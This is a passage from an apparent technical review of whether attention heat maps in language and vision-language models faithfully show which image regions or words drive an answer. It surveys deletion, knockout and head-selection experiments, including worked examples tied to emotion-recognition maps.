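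Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler model that processes each word separately. Agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the reviews and the posts. On a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts, it was 0.84, compared with 0.17 for the recurrent network. They suspect that agreement is lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information between words before the attention layer, while the heat map assigns the weights to the original words. Image patches have the same problem after an encoder. The comparison shows that the objection is more than theoretical, but it doesn't prove that mixing causes equally large errors in vision-language models.

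To test the second premise, they changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". Moving that attention to "was" gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the difference they found was close to the maximum possible. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

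The same year, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set the attention weights of chosen words to zero in trained models and checked how the output changed. Their premise was that words with large weights should matter most. According to *AnswerMap*, they found that attention is only a noisy predictor of a word's importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made two objections to Jain and Wallace's experiments with altered weights. First, a trained model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it would not have produced the weights that a researcher puts in by hand. Second, if another set of weights leads to the same prediction, the original weights can still be an explanation, just not the only one. A classifier that combines the vectors of 179 words, the average length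 of a film review in the data, into a single score can reach that score in countless ways.

They also tested whether the models needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score for news articles only from 96.4 to 96.0, so we would expect changing the weights to have little effect on such a task. For diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 77.5 to 70.6. Xi and colleagues' experiment with noise gives a similar reason not to infer much from the maps of some heads in vision-language models.

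In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights of a trained recurrent model to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 90.5 with these weights, 88.8 with weights it learned itself and 86.3 with equal weights. So the recurrent model's weights do contain information about which words matter.

To address their own objection, they then trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original but with different attention. This was harder than choosing weights separately for each text, but one model for film reviews kept an F1 score of 90.5 with attention that differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. When they used weights from such models to guide the simple model, its score on film reviews dropped to 70.0. But on one of the four tasks, distinguishing types of anaemia,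 these weights worked as well as the originals.

The reply shows that a model's own weights may explain something even if other weights would have given the same answer. It does not challenge the first half of Jain and Wallace's case, the experiments on agreement with other measures, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call "convincing". They also accept that their own results should give pause to anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. Their point about hand-made weights applies to some extent to Serrano and Smith, who also edited trained models. But setting a weight to zero tests only whether the model needed that word, so the result depends less on whether the model would ever have produced such weights.

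Some of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, several different explanations can be acceptable. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the three papers are instead concerned with faithfulness, meaning how responsible each word is for the prediction. It then asks why anyone who wants to measure this would choose attention over methods designed to do so, such as gradients. The same question applies to the emotion maps, since the weights of Llama-3.2-11B are public and gradients are available.

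The dispute was never clearly resolved. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that it was "unlikely to be resolved soon", and Wahba and colleagues still described the question as debated in late 2026. The old experiments can't settle it for vision-language models, which have many layers of attention and answer in free text.

### Evidence for the answer or against it

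Attention weights are never negative, but a token can still push the model away from its answer. Suppose the person in the invented example is smiling, and the face's value toward "fear" is −0.4 instead of 0.1. The face now contributes −0.24 and the total falls to 0.08, but the map does not change. If the model still answers "fear", the brightest part of the map is evidence against that answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They take the word or image region with the largest weight, remove it, and compute

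ΔC = confidence with everything − confidence without that region

where confidence is the probability of the model's original answer. If the region supported the answer, ΔC is positive. If the model becomes more confident without it, the explanation has failed the test. Removal can produce unnatural inputs, so they averaged the results over three ways of doing it.

Raw attention failed in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. The gradient estimates whether more attention to that part of the input would raise or lower the model's confidence.

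Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign of the gradient, but their results suggest that its size also helps. On VQA 2.0, attention combined with only the sign failed in 27% of cases, compared with 25% for attention combined with only the size. The size doesn't show whether a region supports or opposes an answer, so it must have helped by picking out different regions. Raw attention seems both to leave out the direction of an effect and to often highlight a region whose effect is small.

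Taking the size of the values into account still doesn't show the direction of their influence. Liu and colleagues tested attention multiplied by the length of the value vectors, and it was among the worst methods, with failures of around 40% on some image models. Kang and colleagues' measure of contribution is also a length, so it can show that a sink adds almost nothing, but not whether a mouth supports or counts against the answer "fear".

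Common faithfulness scores missed these failures. Comprehensiveness, for example, was about the same for explanations that passed and those that failed. Liu and colleagues think this is because such scores depend on many regions at once, which hides an error in the top one. Failures also became more common as they added layers to their text models, which is a reason to expect them in Llama-3.2-11B, with its 40 layers. But the 40% failure rate can't be carried over to Llama, because their image models were older and some worked with whole detected objects instead of patches.

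### When a map would be right

We know from theory that an attention map can mislead, but not that the emotion maps do. If the face, the hand and the background in the invented example all had the same value toward "fear", their contributions would be proportional to their weights, and the map would rank them correctly. The map would also be a good guide if the head mattered to the answer, later layers preserved its contribution, and each token held mostly information from its own patch.

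Real heads probably range from close to this ideal to far from it, and the same head may be close on one photograph and far off on another. It has to be measured how often the model's answer depends on the face when the face is bright on the map.

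## Whether the highlighted regions matter to the answer

The most direct way to find out whether a highlighted region matters to the answer is a deletion test. Researchers cover the region, ask the model the same question again, and count how many answers change. They compare this with the effect of covering a random region of the same size, because covering any part of a photograph can change some answers. Other tests leave the image as it is and check whether some property of the map is related to correct answers.

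### Sharp maps and correct answers

Many people trust an answer more if the attention map shows one compact bright spot. Mann and colleagues tested whether this trust is justified, using three open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They pooled 3,090 questions, mostly about counting, spatial relations and whether an object is present.

They measured how concentrated each map was in two ways. One is entropy,

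H = −Σ m(j) log m(j)

where m(j) is patch j's share of the attention to the image. H is 0 when a single patch gets all the attention, and largest when every patch gets the same amount. The other is the number of separate bright spots that remain after discarding the weaker parts of the map.

The correlation with correct answers was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of spots. Both 95% confidence intervals stay within 0.05 of zero, so any simple relation must be very weak. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single compact spot when it was asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", but it wrongly answered no.

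Mann and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from the attention maps whether an answer was correct. Classifiers that used 11 features of the maps were right 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA scored 0.725, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used the model's internal vectors from a single layer scored 0.956. LLaVA's attention therefore holds some information about whether the answer is right, but not in a form that people could see on a heat map.

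These results are evidence against treating sharp maps as a sign of reliability. They are weaker evidence about whether the bright regions matter to the answer, because a map can be sharp and highlight the wrong object. A model can also depend entirely on the region it highlights and still give a wrong answer, for example by mistaking a grimace for a smile.

Mann and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the 30% of patches that got the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they conclude that attention is "causally necessary". But they don't report how much accuracy changes when a random 30% of patches is masked. Their only random control was in a separate experiment, where they switched off individual neurons.

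Masking random patches can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, did this to test how robust their method was. The gains they report imply that, without their method, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered under 12% of TextVQA questions correctly when a random 30% of patches was masked. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, which is easy to destroy, so random masking would probably do less harm to questions about objects. Still, much of the 8.2-point drop could come from losing nearly a third of the image, regardless of which part was masked.

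Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same experiments with the same numbers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They also say that other models, including the Llama-3.2-Vision family used to produce the emotion maps, may behave differently from the three they tested.

### AnswerMap and its two tests

*AnswerMap* does include random controls. The paper proposes a heat map that doesn't use attention and compares it with several older kinds.

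To make the map, the researchers cut the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. They show the model one strip at a time, without the rest of the image, and ask whether the thing in question is in it. They record the probability of "yes" for each strip and multiply:

M(i, j) = p(row i) × p(column j)

If the third row has a probability of 0.9 and the fifth column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets their product, 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.09. Sixteen questions are enough for a map of 64 cells. The shortcut fails when two objects match the question. If they are in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners, where one object's row crosses the other's column.

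In the first test, called agreement, the model gets a description of an object and points to it by giving coordinates. The score is the probability that the map is brighter in the cell containing that point than in a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. On 800 descriptions with Qwen3-VL-4B, AnswerMap scored 0.82 and attention scored 0.38. The paper attributes attention's low score to attention sinks, which stay bright whatever the description is.

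The attention scores may be too low. The researchers tried all 36 layers on 200 examples and chose one as the best, but the last layer scored higher, at 0.46. The same happened on two other datasets, so they seem to have chosen the layer by another criterion. The test also suits AnswerMap, because both the point and the map come from asking the model where something is.

In the second test, deletion, the researchers replaced the eight brightest cells (12.5% of the image) with grey and asked the same question again. They used 400 questions from TextVQA and 800 from GQA, which covers objects and how they relate. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that changed.

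| Cells removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest in AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Brightest in occlusion map | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Brightest in attention combined with gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Brightest in attention, chosen layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Brightest in attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

An occlusion map comes from greying out one cell at a time and scoring each by its effect on the answer.

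On TextVQA, removing the cells that attention highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as removing random cells, so the attention map contained useful information. On GQA, removing the highlighted cells had no more effect than removing random ones. Blurring the cells instead of greying them out made little difference on TextVQA, where it changed 19.3% of answers for highlighted cells and 8.7% for random cells.

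The researchers are testing their own method with a test that favours it, because AnswerMap and occlusion, like the deletion test, work by altering images and recording the model's answers. This similarity is also a good argument for such methods, since changing a region shows whether it affects the answer. AnswerMap's lead over plain occlusion is small on larger models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the region AnswerMap picked changed 51.1% of answers, compared with 50.3% for occlusion, and the gap was also under one point on Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-8B. The deletion results for these larger models don't include attention, so its poor result comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters.

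AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on closed models, where outsiders cannot read the attention. The paper shows example maps from GPT-6-sol, made through OpenAI's public interface, but gives no test scores for them. AnswerMap might also work for the closed models in emotion studies if their providers release these probabilities. However, its maps could favour faces even if the model used posture when it had the whole picture, because a face often fits into one strip while a posture usually extends over several.

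### Tests in which attention did well

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) found the largest effect in any of these deletion tests. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, they tested their model on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in photographs. Masking random regions lowered the model's score from 83.8% to 77.7%, while masking the same number of regions highlighted by its attention lowered it to 36.5%.

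This is strong evidence that the map highlighted what the model needed, but the map shows attention inside a module that Zhu and colleagues added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The module looks up details in the image whenever the model writes something that needs checking. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and, to a lesser degree, for module attention that resembled a map from SigLIP, another vision model. The result can't be extended to the ordinary attention of a language model without such training.

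The masks also covered the image itself, so they hid the region from every part of the model. The test shows that the region mattered, but it can't show that information from the region reached the answer through the module whose attention the map displays.

Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combined the language model's ordinary attention to the image across all heads and layers to see which parts of a chart the model used for each word of its answer. They report that a deletion measure confirmed the maps were faithful. Charts may suit attention maps because the number or label that answers a question often appears in only one place.

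A smaller test in *Seeing It or Not?* (2025), with only eight examples, revealed each image bit by bit, starting with the brightest parts of a map. The model's confidence rose earlier with attention maps from LLaVA-1.5's last layers than with maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method, applied to the vision encoder.

### Attention on the evidence and a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* supports both sides of this debate. Liu and colleagues used questions about text in photographs, documents, infographics and receipts, where people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer. They checked whether patches inside the boxes got more attention than patches outside, using the same kind of score as the pointing test. Here the score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance.

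Attention averaged over the second half of the layers scored between 66 and 80 on six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, far better than in the AnswerMap pointing test. Attention in the deeper layers was still stronger on the evidence when the model answered incorrectly. In one case in *Seeing but Not Believing*, a model refused to answer although its attention was on the right place. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar failures, where the attention map shows the correct region but the text gives it the wrong attribute.

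Overlap with human boxes shows only that a map is plausible. The wrong answers suggest that the models sometimes didn't use the evidence, or used it badly, and the maps for those answers wouldn't explain the mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also darkened the areas of the images that received little attention, left the attended areas brighter, and asked the models again. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma 3 27B. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed these scores by less than a percentage point. The attended areas therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't fully used.

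LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. But for technical reasons, the researchers made its highlights from the attention of Qwen2.5-VL. The gain shows that Qwen2.5-VL's maps contained information about the question, but it doesn't show what LLaVA-NeXT had used for its own answers.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a stricter test, because radiologists have marked where a disease is visible and software can edit it out. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, started from questions such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three checks:

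1. The model answered the original question correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

This left 3,940 samples from six models. In each sample, the researchers knew that the marked region was necessary for that model's answer, which human-drawn boxes alone can't establish.

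Xiong and colleagues turned each heat map into a box and measured its overlap with the marked region by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. On the questions the models answered directly, attention scored 15.9%, 6.9% and 14.3% on the three X-ray datasets. Occlusion scored higher, at 22.2%, 13.6% and 20.6%, but was still far from reliable. They conclude that none of the 11 existing methods they tried can be trusted to find the evidence. Their own method, which covers whole anatomical regions such as a lung and measures the effect, scored 54.3%, 14.9% and 33.0%.

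The low overlap for attention is partly due to size. Another method in the comparison drew boxes around nearly the whole image, so its results show the average share of the image that the marked regions filled. A box placed without knowledge of the disease should have about that share of its area inside the region.

| Dataset | Share of image inside marked region | Share of attention box inside marked region |
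|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 39% | 48% |
| VinDr-CXR | 8% | 11% |
| PadChest-GR | 23% | 31% |

By this standard, attention did somewhat better than chance on all three datasets, although its boxes were usually too small to cover much of the region. Some of the advantage may come from position, because the heart and lungs are near the middle of an X-ray. Attention rollout did much worse than chance, with 13%, 2% and 9% of its boxes inside the region.

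In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered one small square of an X-ray at a time and measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They checked whether the squares that mattered most had also received the most attention. On the PadChest dataset, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.098 for MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The attention maps also overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes than with random boxes elsewhere in the image.

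LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its attention correlated with effects that were close to zero. A good correlation therefore means little unless the model uses the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested their overlap measures on two ordinary X-ray classifiers to check that the measures could detect a good map. Both classifiers passed, which makes it less likely that the measures were at fault. MedGemma's correlation between attention and importance was 0.061 on VinDr-CXR, compared with −0.098 on another dataset. Correlations this small, with a sign that depends on the dataset, show that attention was a poor guide to importance, but not that the models systematically attend to the wrong places.

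### Why the results disagree

The task explains some of the differences. Attention did relatively well when the answer was a word or a small detail in one place, as in TextVQA, documents and V*. It failed on GQA, where a model can often infer a relation from the rest of the scene. Removing AnswerMap's region also changed far fewer answers on GQA than on TextVQA, so the GQA answers seem to depend less on any one part of the image. The task can't explain all of the differences, because removing AnswerMap's region still changed 22.4% of the GQA answers, while removing attention's region changed only 3.0%.

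Results also vary between models of the same family. In the AnswerMap pointing test, attention scored 0.38 on Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.63 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers chose a separate layer for each model, so the difference may reflect the choice of layer as much as the model's size.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, how well attention finds the evidence depends heavily on the layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention scored 59 in the first half of the layers and 80 in the second half. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 85 by using only the best 10% of layers, which they identified using about a hundred labelled pictures. When a patch had more than ten times the attention of every neighbour, they also replaced its value with the neighbours' average, which probably removed many attention sinks. Their results therefore support using a map made from selected layers and cleaned of outliers, which may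 look quite different from a plain average over heads and layers.

Training can make a map look better without making it more faithful. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested a version of MedGemma with additional training across all its layers. The brightest point of its attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 43% of cases, up from 7%, but on PadChest the correlation between attention and importance fell from −0.098 to −0.168.

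Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that attention may be faithful for one picture and not for the next, even in the same model. According to *AnswerMap*, they found that faithfulness varies with the input, and that often no single attended region is necessary on its own. Wahba and colleagues summarise the wider research similarly: attention highlights the necessary regions in some settings but not in others. If so, an average over thousands of questions can hide a group for which the maps are faithful, and a few convincing examples can hide the failures.

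### Evidence that appears twice

If the model's answer stays the same whichever single attended region is deleted, the map may be wrong, or the model may have had more evidence than it needed. Deleting one region at a time can't distinguish these cases. For example, if a smile and raised arms are each sufficient for the answer "happiness", a map that correctly highlights the smile will fail this test.

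The question can also be the second source of evidence. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example "Is there a tennis racket?" The wording already suggests an answer, so removing the relevant part of the image may hardly affect the model's confidence. An ordinary deletion test then gives a bad score to a map that highlights exactly that part.

To address this, they remove evidence from the image and the text, first separately and then together. If f is the model's confidence in its answer, the calculation is

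S = f(nothing removed) − f(image evidence removed) − f(text evidence removed) + f(both removed)

Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9. If the model needs both kinds of evidence, removing either or both might lower it to 0.1. S is then 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. If either kind is enough, removing one leaves the confidence at 0.9 and removing both lowers it to 0.1, so S is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The full measure repeats this for different amounts of evidence and averages the result with a similar score for adding evidence to an empty input.

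The researchers used it to compare eight methods on three models and three sets of questions. Methods based on attention did best. Attention rollout scored 0.101 and AttnLRP, which traces an answer back through the layers, scored 0.102. Random rankings scored 0.073, and two methods designed for vision-language models each scored 0.081. The advantage was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation across questions, which was more than 0.1.

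Rollout's good result is surprising after its failures on TextVQA and X-rays, but Ky and colleagues may be measuring something different. Each method had to rank the words of the question as well as the patches of the image, and the score depends on how the chosen words and patches work together. A method could earn part of its score by picking the right words, so a good score doesn't prove that its map shows where the visual evidence is.

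They also found that conventional tests ranked the methods differently. The ranking from removing parts of the image had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the ranking from removing words. This is a reason for caution about any claim that one kind of map is the most faithful, including claims based on the AnswerMap deletion test, which changes only the image.

As it stands, the new measure isn't suited to the emotion maps. Ky and colleagues left out tasks with a fixed prompt because researchers learn little from its words, and Saim and colleagues asked the same question about every photograph. But the arithmetic would work just as well for two parts of an image. A researcher could cover the face, the body and then both, and calculate S from the model's confidence in its original answer. A strongly negative S would mean that either the face or the body alone could support the answer, while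 a strongly positive S would mean that the model needed both.

### Unnatural images

Another weakness of deletion is that it creates images unlike those the model was trained on. Eight grey squares in a photograph may disrupt the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the missing content. The random control corrects for this only partly, since a grey square on a person may be more disruptive than one on a wall.

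Researchers can reduce the problem by trying several kinds of cover. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, by covering the regions radiologists had boxed and comparing the effect with covering random boxes of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologists' boxes had a larger effect whether the cover was grey or blurred, so the grey probably didn't cause the result. On PadChest, they found no clear difference. Xiong and colleagues used an image editor to produce an X-ray without the disease, which should look more natural than one with a grey square. But an editor can introduce errors, and the group's third check was meant to exclude models that react to any edit.

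In that third check, Xiong and colleagues kept only questions for which the marked region was necessary and changes elsewhere had no effect. This excluded cases where more than one region gave the same evidence. Their results therefore apply to answers that depend on one region, while judgments of emotion in everyday photographs may often depend on several.

None of these tests used questions about emotion, and none used Llama-3.2-11B. A deletion test of that model's emotion maps would need photographs that it labels correctly when nothing is covered. The random control would also need more care than in most of these studies, because random patches in a photograph of a person outdoors mostly fall on grass, trees or sky, and a map would beat them just by finding the person. Testing whether the face matters more than the rest of the person would require comparing the effect of covering the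 face with the effect of covering an equally large area of the body.

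## Tests that block attention inside the model

Researchers can also block the model's attention to chosen image tokens without covering or blurring any of the photograph. This technique, called attention knockout, can target a single head or layer, whereas changing the image affects the whole model.

### How a knockout works

To block a token, the researcher sets its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it a weight of exactly 0. The remaining weights all grow by the same factor, so that they still add up to 1. If the head loses access to a set of tokens R, each remaining token k gets

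α′(k) = α(k) / (1 − Σ α(j))

where the sum runs over the blocked tokens j in R. The model then finishes its computation, and the researcher measures how much the score or probability of the answer has changed.

The blocked information can still reach the answer by other routes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes in its appendix that its knockouts do not remove the image tokens, untargeted attention links, or the keys and values computed before the intervention. If a researcher blocks the tokens at a face's position, the encoder may already have mixed information about the smile into the tokens for the neck or the background. A word token may also have picked up information from the face in an earlier layer. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model could answer without the face.

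Llama-3.2-11B has fewer of these routes. Its image tokens don't change after the encoder and adapter, so if the face tokens were blocked for every word in all eight cross-attention layers, the only face information left would be what the encoder had already mixed into other image tokens.

Knockout, like unnatural images, can put a model in conditions it wasn't trained on. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the face, blocking the face multiplies its other weights by ten, and the head may produce an output unlike any in training. Some researchers instead use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used it to find heads that make models repeat a wrong count from the prompt instead of counting the objects in the picture.

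Redundancy can also hide an effect, because blocking one head may change nothing if another supplies the same information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence than visualising them, but notes that models can lose most of their heads without failing badly.

### The four-token example again

The invented head from the discussion of attention weights put 0.6 of its attention on the face, 0.2 on the hand and 0.1 each on the background and a sink, and pushed the output toward "fear" by a total of 0.38. The table shows what happens when attention to each token is blocked in turn.

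| Token blocked | Push toward "fear" | Original push minus new push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | |
| Face | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Hand | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Background | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Sink | 0.42 | −0.04 |

The most attended token lowered the answer's score because it drew attention away from the hand. The score fell only when the attention head could not attend to the hand.

A separate knockout for every head and every word takes a lot of computation, so Wahba and colleagues estimate the result from gradients:

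Δ(R) ≈ Σ α(j) (g(j) − ḡ) / (1 − Σ α(j))

Here g(j) is how fast the word's score would rise with more attention to token j, and ḡ is the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. Both sums run over the blocked tokens. In the example, g(j) is token j's value toward "fear", and ḡ is 0.38. For the face, the formula gives 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.38) / 0.4 = −0.42, the same as the full calculation.

The match is exact because the example's score is a plain weighted sum. In a real model, a feed-forward network and a normalisation step come between the head and the score, so the formula gives only an estimate. The estimate is still very good for ranking heads. When Wahba and colleagues compared it with exact knockouts on six models, the median rank correlation was at least 0.999 for each model.

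### Choosing heads by their effect

WISH, which Wahba and colleagues built on this formula, scores every head for every word the model writes. It measures the word's score right after the head's layer by applying the model's final output step to the unfinished vector. It counts only the image tokens that support the word, because strong evidence for the word in one place and against it in another could otherwise cancel out and leave the head with a score close to zero. The invented head would score 0.28, from the hand alone.

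The method then sorts the heads by score. The scores usually fall steeply at first and then level off, and WISH keeps the heads before the bend. On average it kept between 57 and 100 heads out of 1,024 to 1,280, depending on the model and dataset.

To test the selection, the researchers took object words from captions that the six models wrote and blocked all the chosen heads from attending to the image at the position where the model predicts the word. The word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on photographs from PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO. A drop of 0.21 leaves a word with 81% of its original probability, and a drop of 1.75 leaves it with 17%. Blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

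They also chose the same number of heads by other criteria, such as the most attention on the image or the most attention inside the object's outline. Averaged over the models, these heads had at most 37% of the effect of the WISH heads. So a head can attend closely to the object that the model is about to name and still contribute little to naming it. Similarly, a head with all its attention on a smile may have little to do with the answer "happiness".

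The comparison favours WISH somewhat, because WISH picks heads by their estimated knockout effect and the test is a knockout. But WISH could still have failed, since it estimates the effect of one head within its own layer, while the test blocks many heads together and measures the model's final output.

Choosing heads by their influence on the final output can produce heat maps that match the named object less well. When Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by their exact effect on the final probability instead of the score in their own layer, the overlap between the maps and the named objects fell by 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points. A head can affect the output through later layers in ways that its own map doesn't show.

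None of the six models has Llama 3.2's separate cross-attention layers. In those layers, blocking only the face would still work, but blocking the whole image would leave a head with nothing to attend to, and the formula would divide by zero.

### Twelve ways to find visual heads

Several groups have looked for "visual heads", small sets of heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, asked how much the result depends on the search method. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and ranked its heads by how much attention each gave to a target picture in a strip of six. They varied three choices:

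- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referred to an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
- The strips consisted of comic panels or COCO photographs.

This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings, and they kept the top 100 heads from each, about 9% of the model's total. To see how much of the variation was chance, they split the data for a single ranking in half and compared the two results.

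| What changed | Heads in common out of 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens whose attention they measured | 49 | 36–79 |

Changing only the tokens whose attention they measured replaced about half of the heads. The kind of picture mattered much less.

To test whether the model needed each set of heads, Kadir and Sonntag showed it a photograph with four possible answers and blocked the set from attending to the image. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, and subtracted the fall for a photograph that didn't contain any of the answers. They compared the results with those for random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

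The two sets found by referring to an object and measuring attention from the question tokens scored 0.116 (comics) and 0.126 (photographs). These scores were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets, which was close to zero. All four sets based on question tokens scored higher than all 20 of the random sets drawn for them, while none of the four based on the last token did. Only the first two results were significant after correcting for testing 12 sets, but the others could not have been, because each was compared with only 20 random sets.

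The result was 19 standard deviations above chance mainly because random sets of heads had almost no effect. In a repeat of the test with the photograph set, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model could still usually name the object without these 100 heads.

The researchers also blocked the 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall. This set scored −0.002, even though it shared 38 to 48 heads with each of the sets based on question tokens. They tested several other sets that might cause general damage when blocked, such as all the heads in three neighbouring layers, and none scored above 0.025. So a head's overall attention to the image did not reliably predict whether the model relied on that head.

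The effect also depended on which text tokens lost access to the image. Blocking the photograph set only at the question and the answer options gave a score of 0.140, at least as high as blocking it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last token of the prompt gave 0.000. The relevant information was apparently already in the text by the time the model reached that token.

This seems to conflict with the results of Wahba and colleagues, who found clear effects when they blocked only the predicting position. The tasks probably explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model can match each option to the picture as it processes the prompt, and then only has to produce a letter. A model writing a caption has no list of options, so it may need to attend to the image again for the next object. An emotion prompt that lists seven labels is more like the multiple-choice test.

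Another version of the necessity test comes closest to what a study of faces would need. The researchers arranged four photographs in a grid and hid one from the chosen heads, either the one with the answer or another of the same size. Both conditions hide the same area, so the difference between their effects can't come from general disruption. The eight sets of heads chosen using question or answer tokens produced 25% to 53% of the largest possible difference, while the four chosen using the last token produced at most 1%.

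If the model needs a head, changing where that head attends should perhaps also change the model's answer, so Kadir and Sonntag tried steering the heads' attention. They added 10,000 to the attention scores of the tokens for one photograph in a grid and subtracted 10,000 from those for the rest of the image, so the chosen heads attended only to that photograph. They then compared the probability of the correct answer when they steered toward the correct photograph and when they steered toward a wrong one.

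No set steered the model better than random sets from the same layers. The most necessary set scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with just one is not very informative. According to Kadir and Sonntag, an earlier study of "gaze heads" by Rohit Gandikota and David Bau used a single random set for its comparison.

The result may apply only to very strong steering. In a small pilot with a bonus of 3 instead of 10,000, the two most necessary sets of heads scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their random sets, which averaged −0.103 and 0.204. One likely reason is that a bonus of 10,000 leaves the text tokens with almost no weight, which also stops the heads from attending to any text. A bonus of 3 raises the target's weight about twentyfold relative to the text, so the heads can still attend to both. Five random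 sets are too few to settle the matter, but given the pilot, it is unsafe to conclude that these heads can't steer the model.

The necessity result held on other models, with some exceptions. The set based on referring questions and question tokens also beat its random sets on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029. A separate test used questions from eight benchmarks on Qwen3-VL-4B and four other models, including Gemma-4-E4B and InternVL3.5-14B. In that test, every set based on question or answer tokens beat the single random set it was compared with. But on Qwen3.5-9B, the set based on the last token scored 0.223, as high as the others.

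### Heads that locate the object in question

Other studies suggest that models rely mostly on very few heads to find an object. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), by the group that developed the test for attention sinks, describes "localization heads", whose attention consistently falls on the object named in the text. The group first kept the heads with high total attention to the image, then chose those with compact maps. The maps of just a few heads were enough to locate objects without additional training.

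This shows that the maps contain the location, but not that the model uses those heads to find it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, point out this gap and try to fill it. They asked models to draw a box around an object described in words, then ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the correct region while the model wrote the box's coordinates. They call the top-ranked heads "visual retrieval heads".

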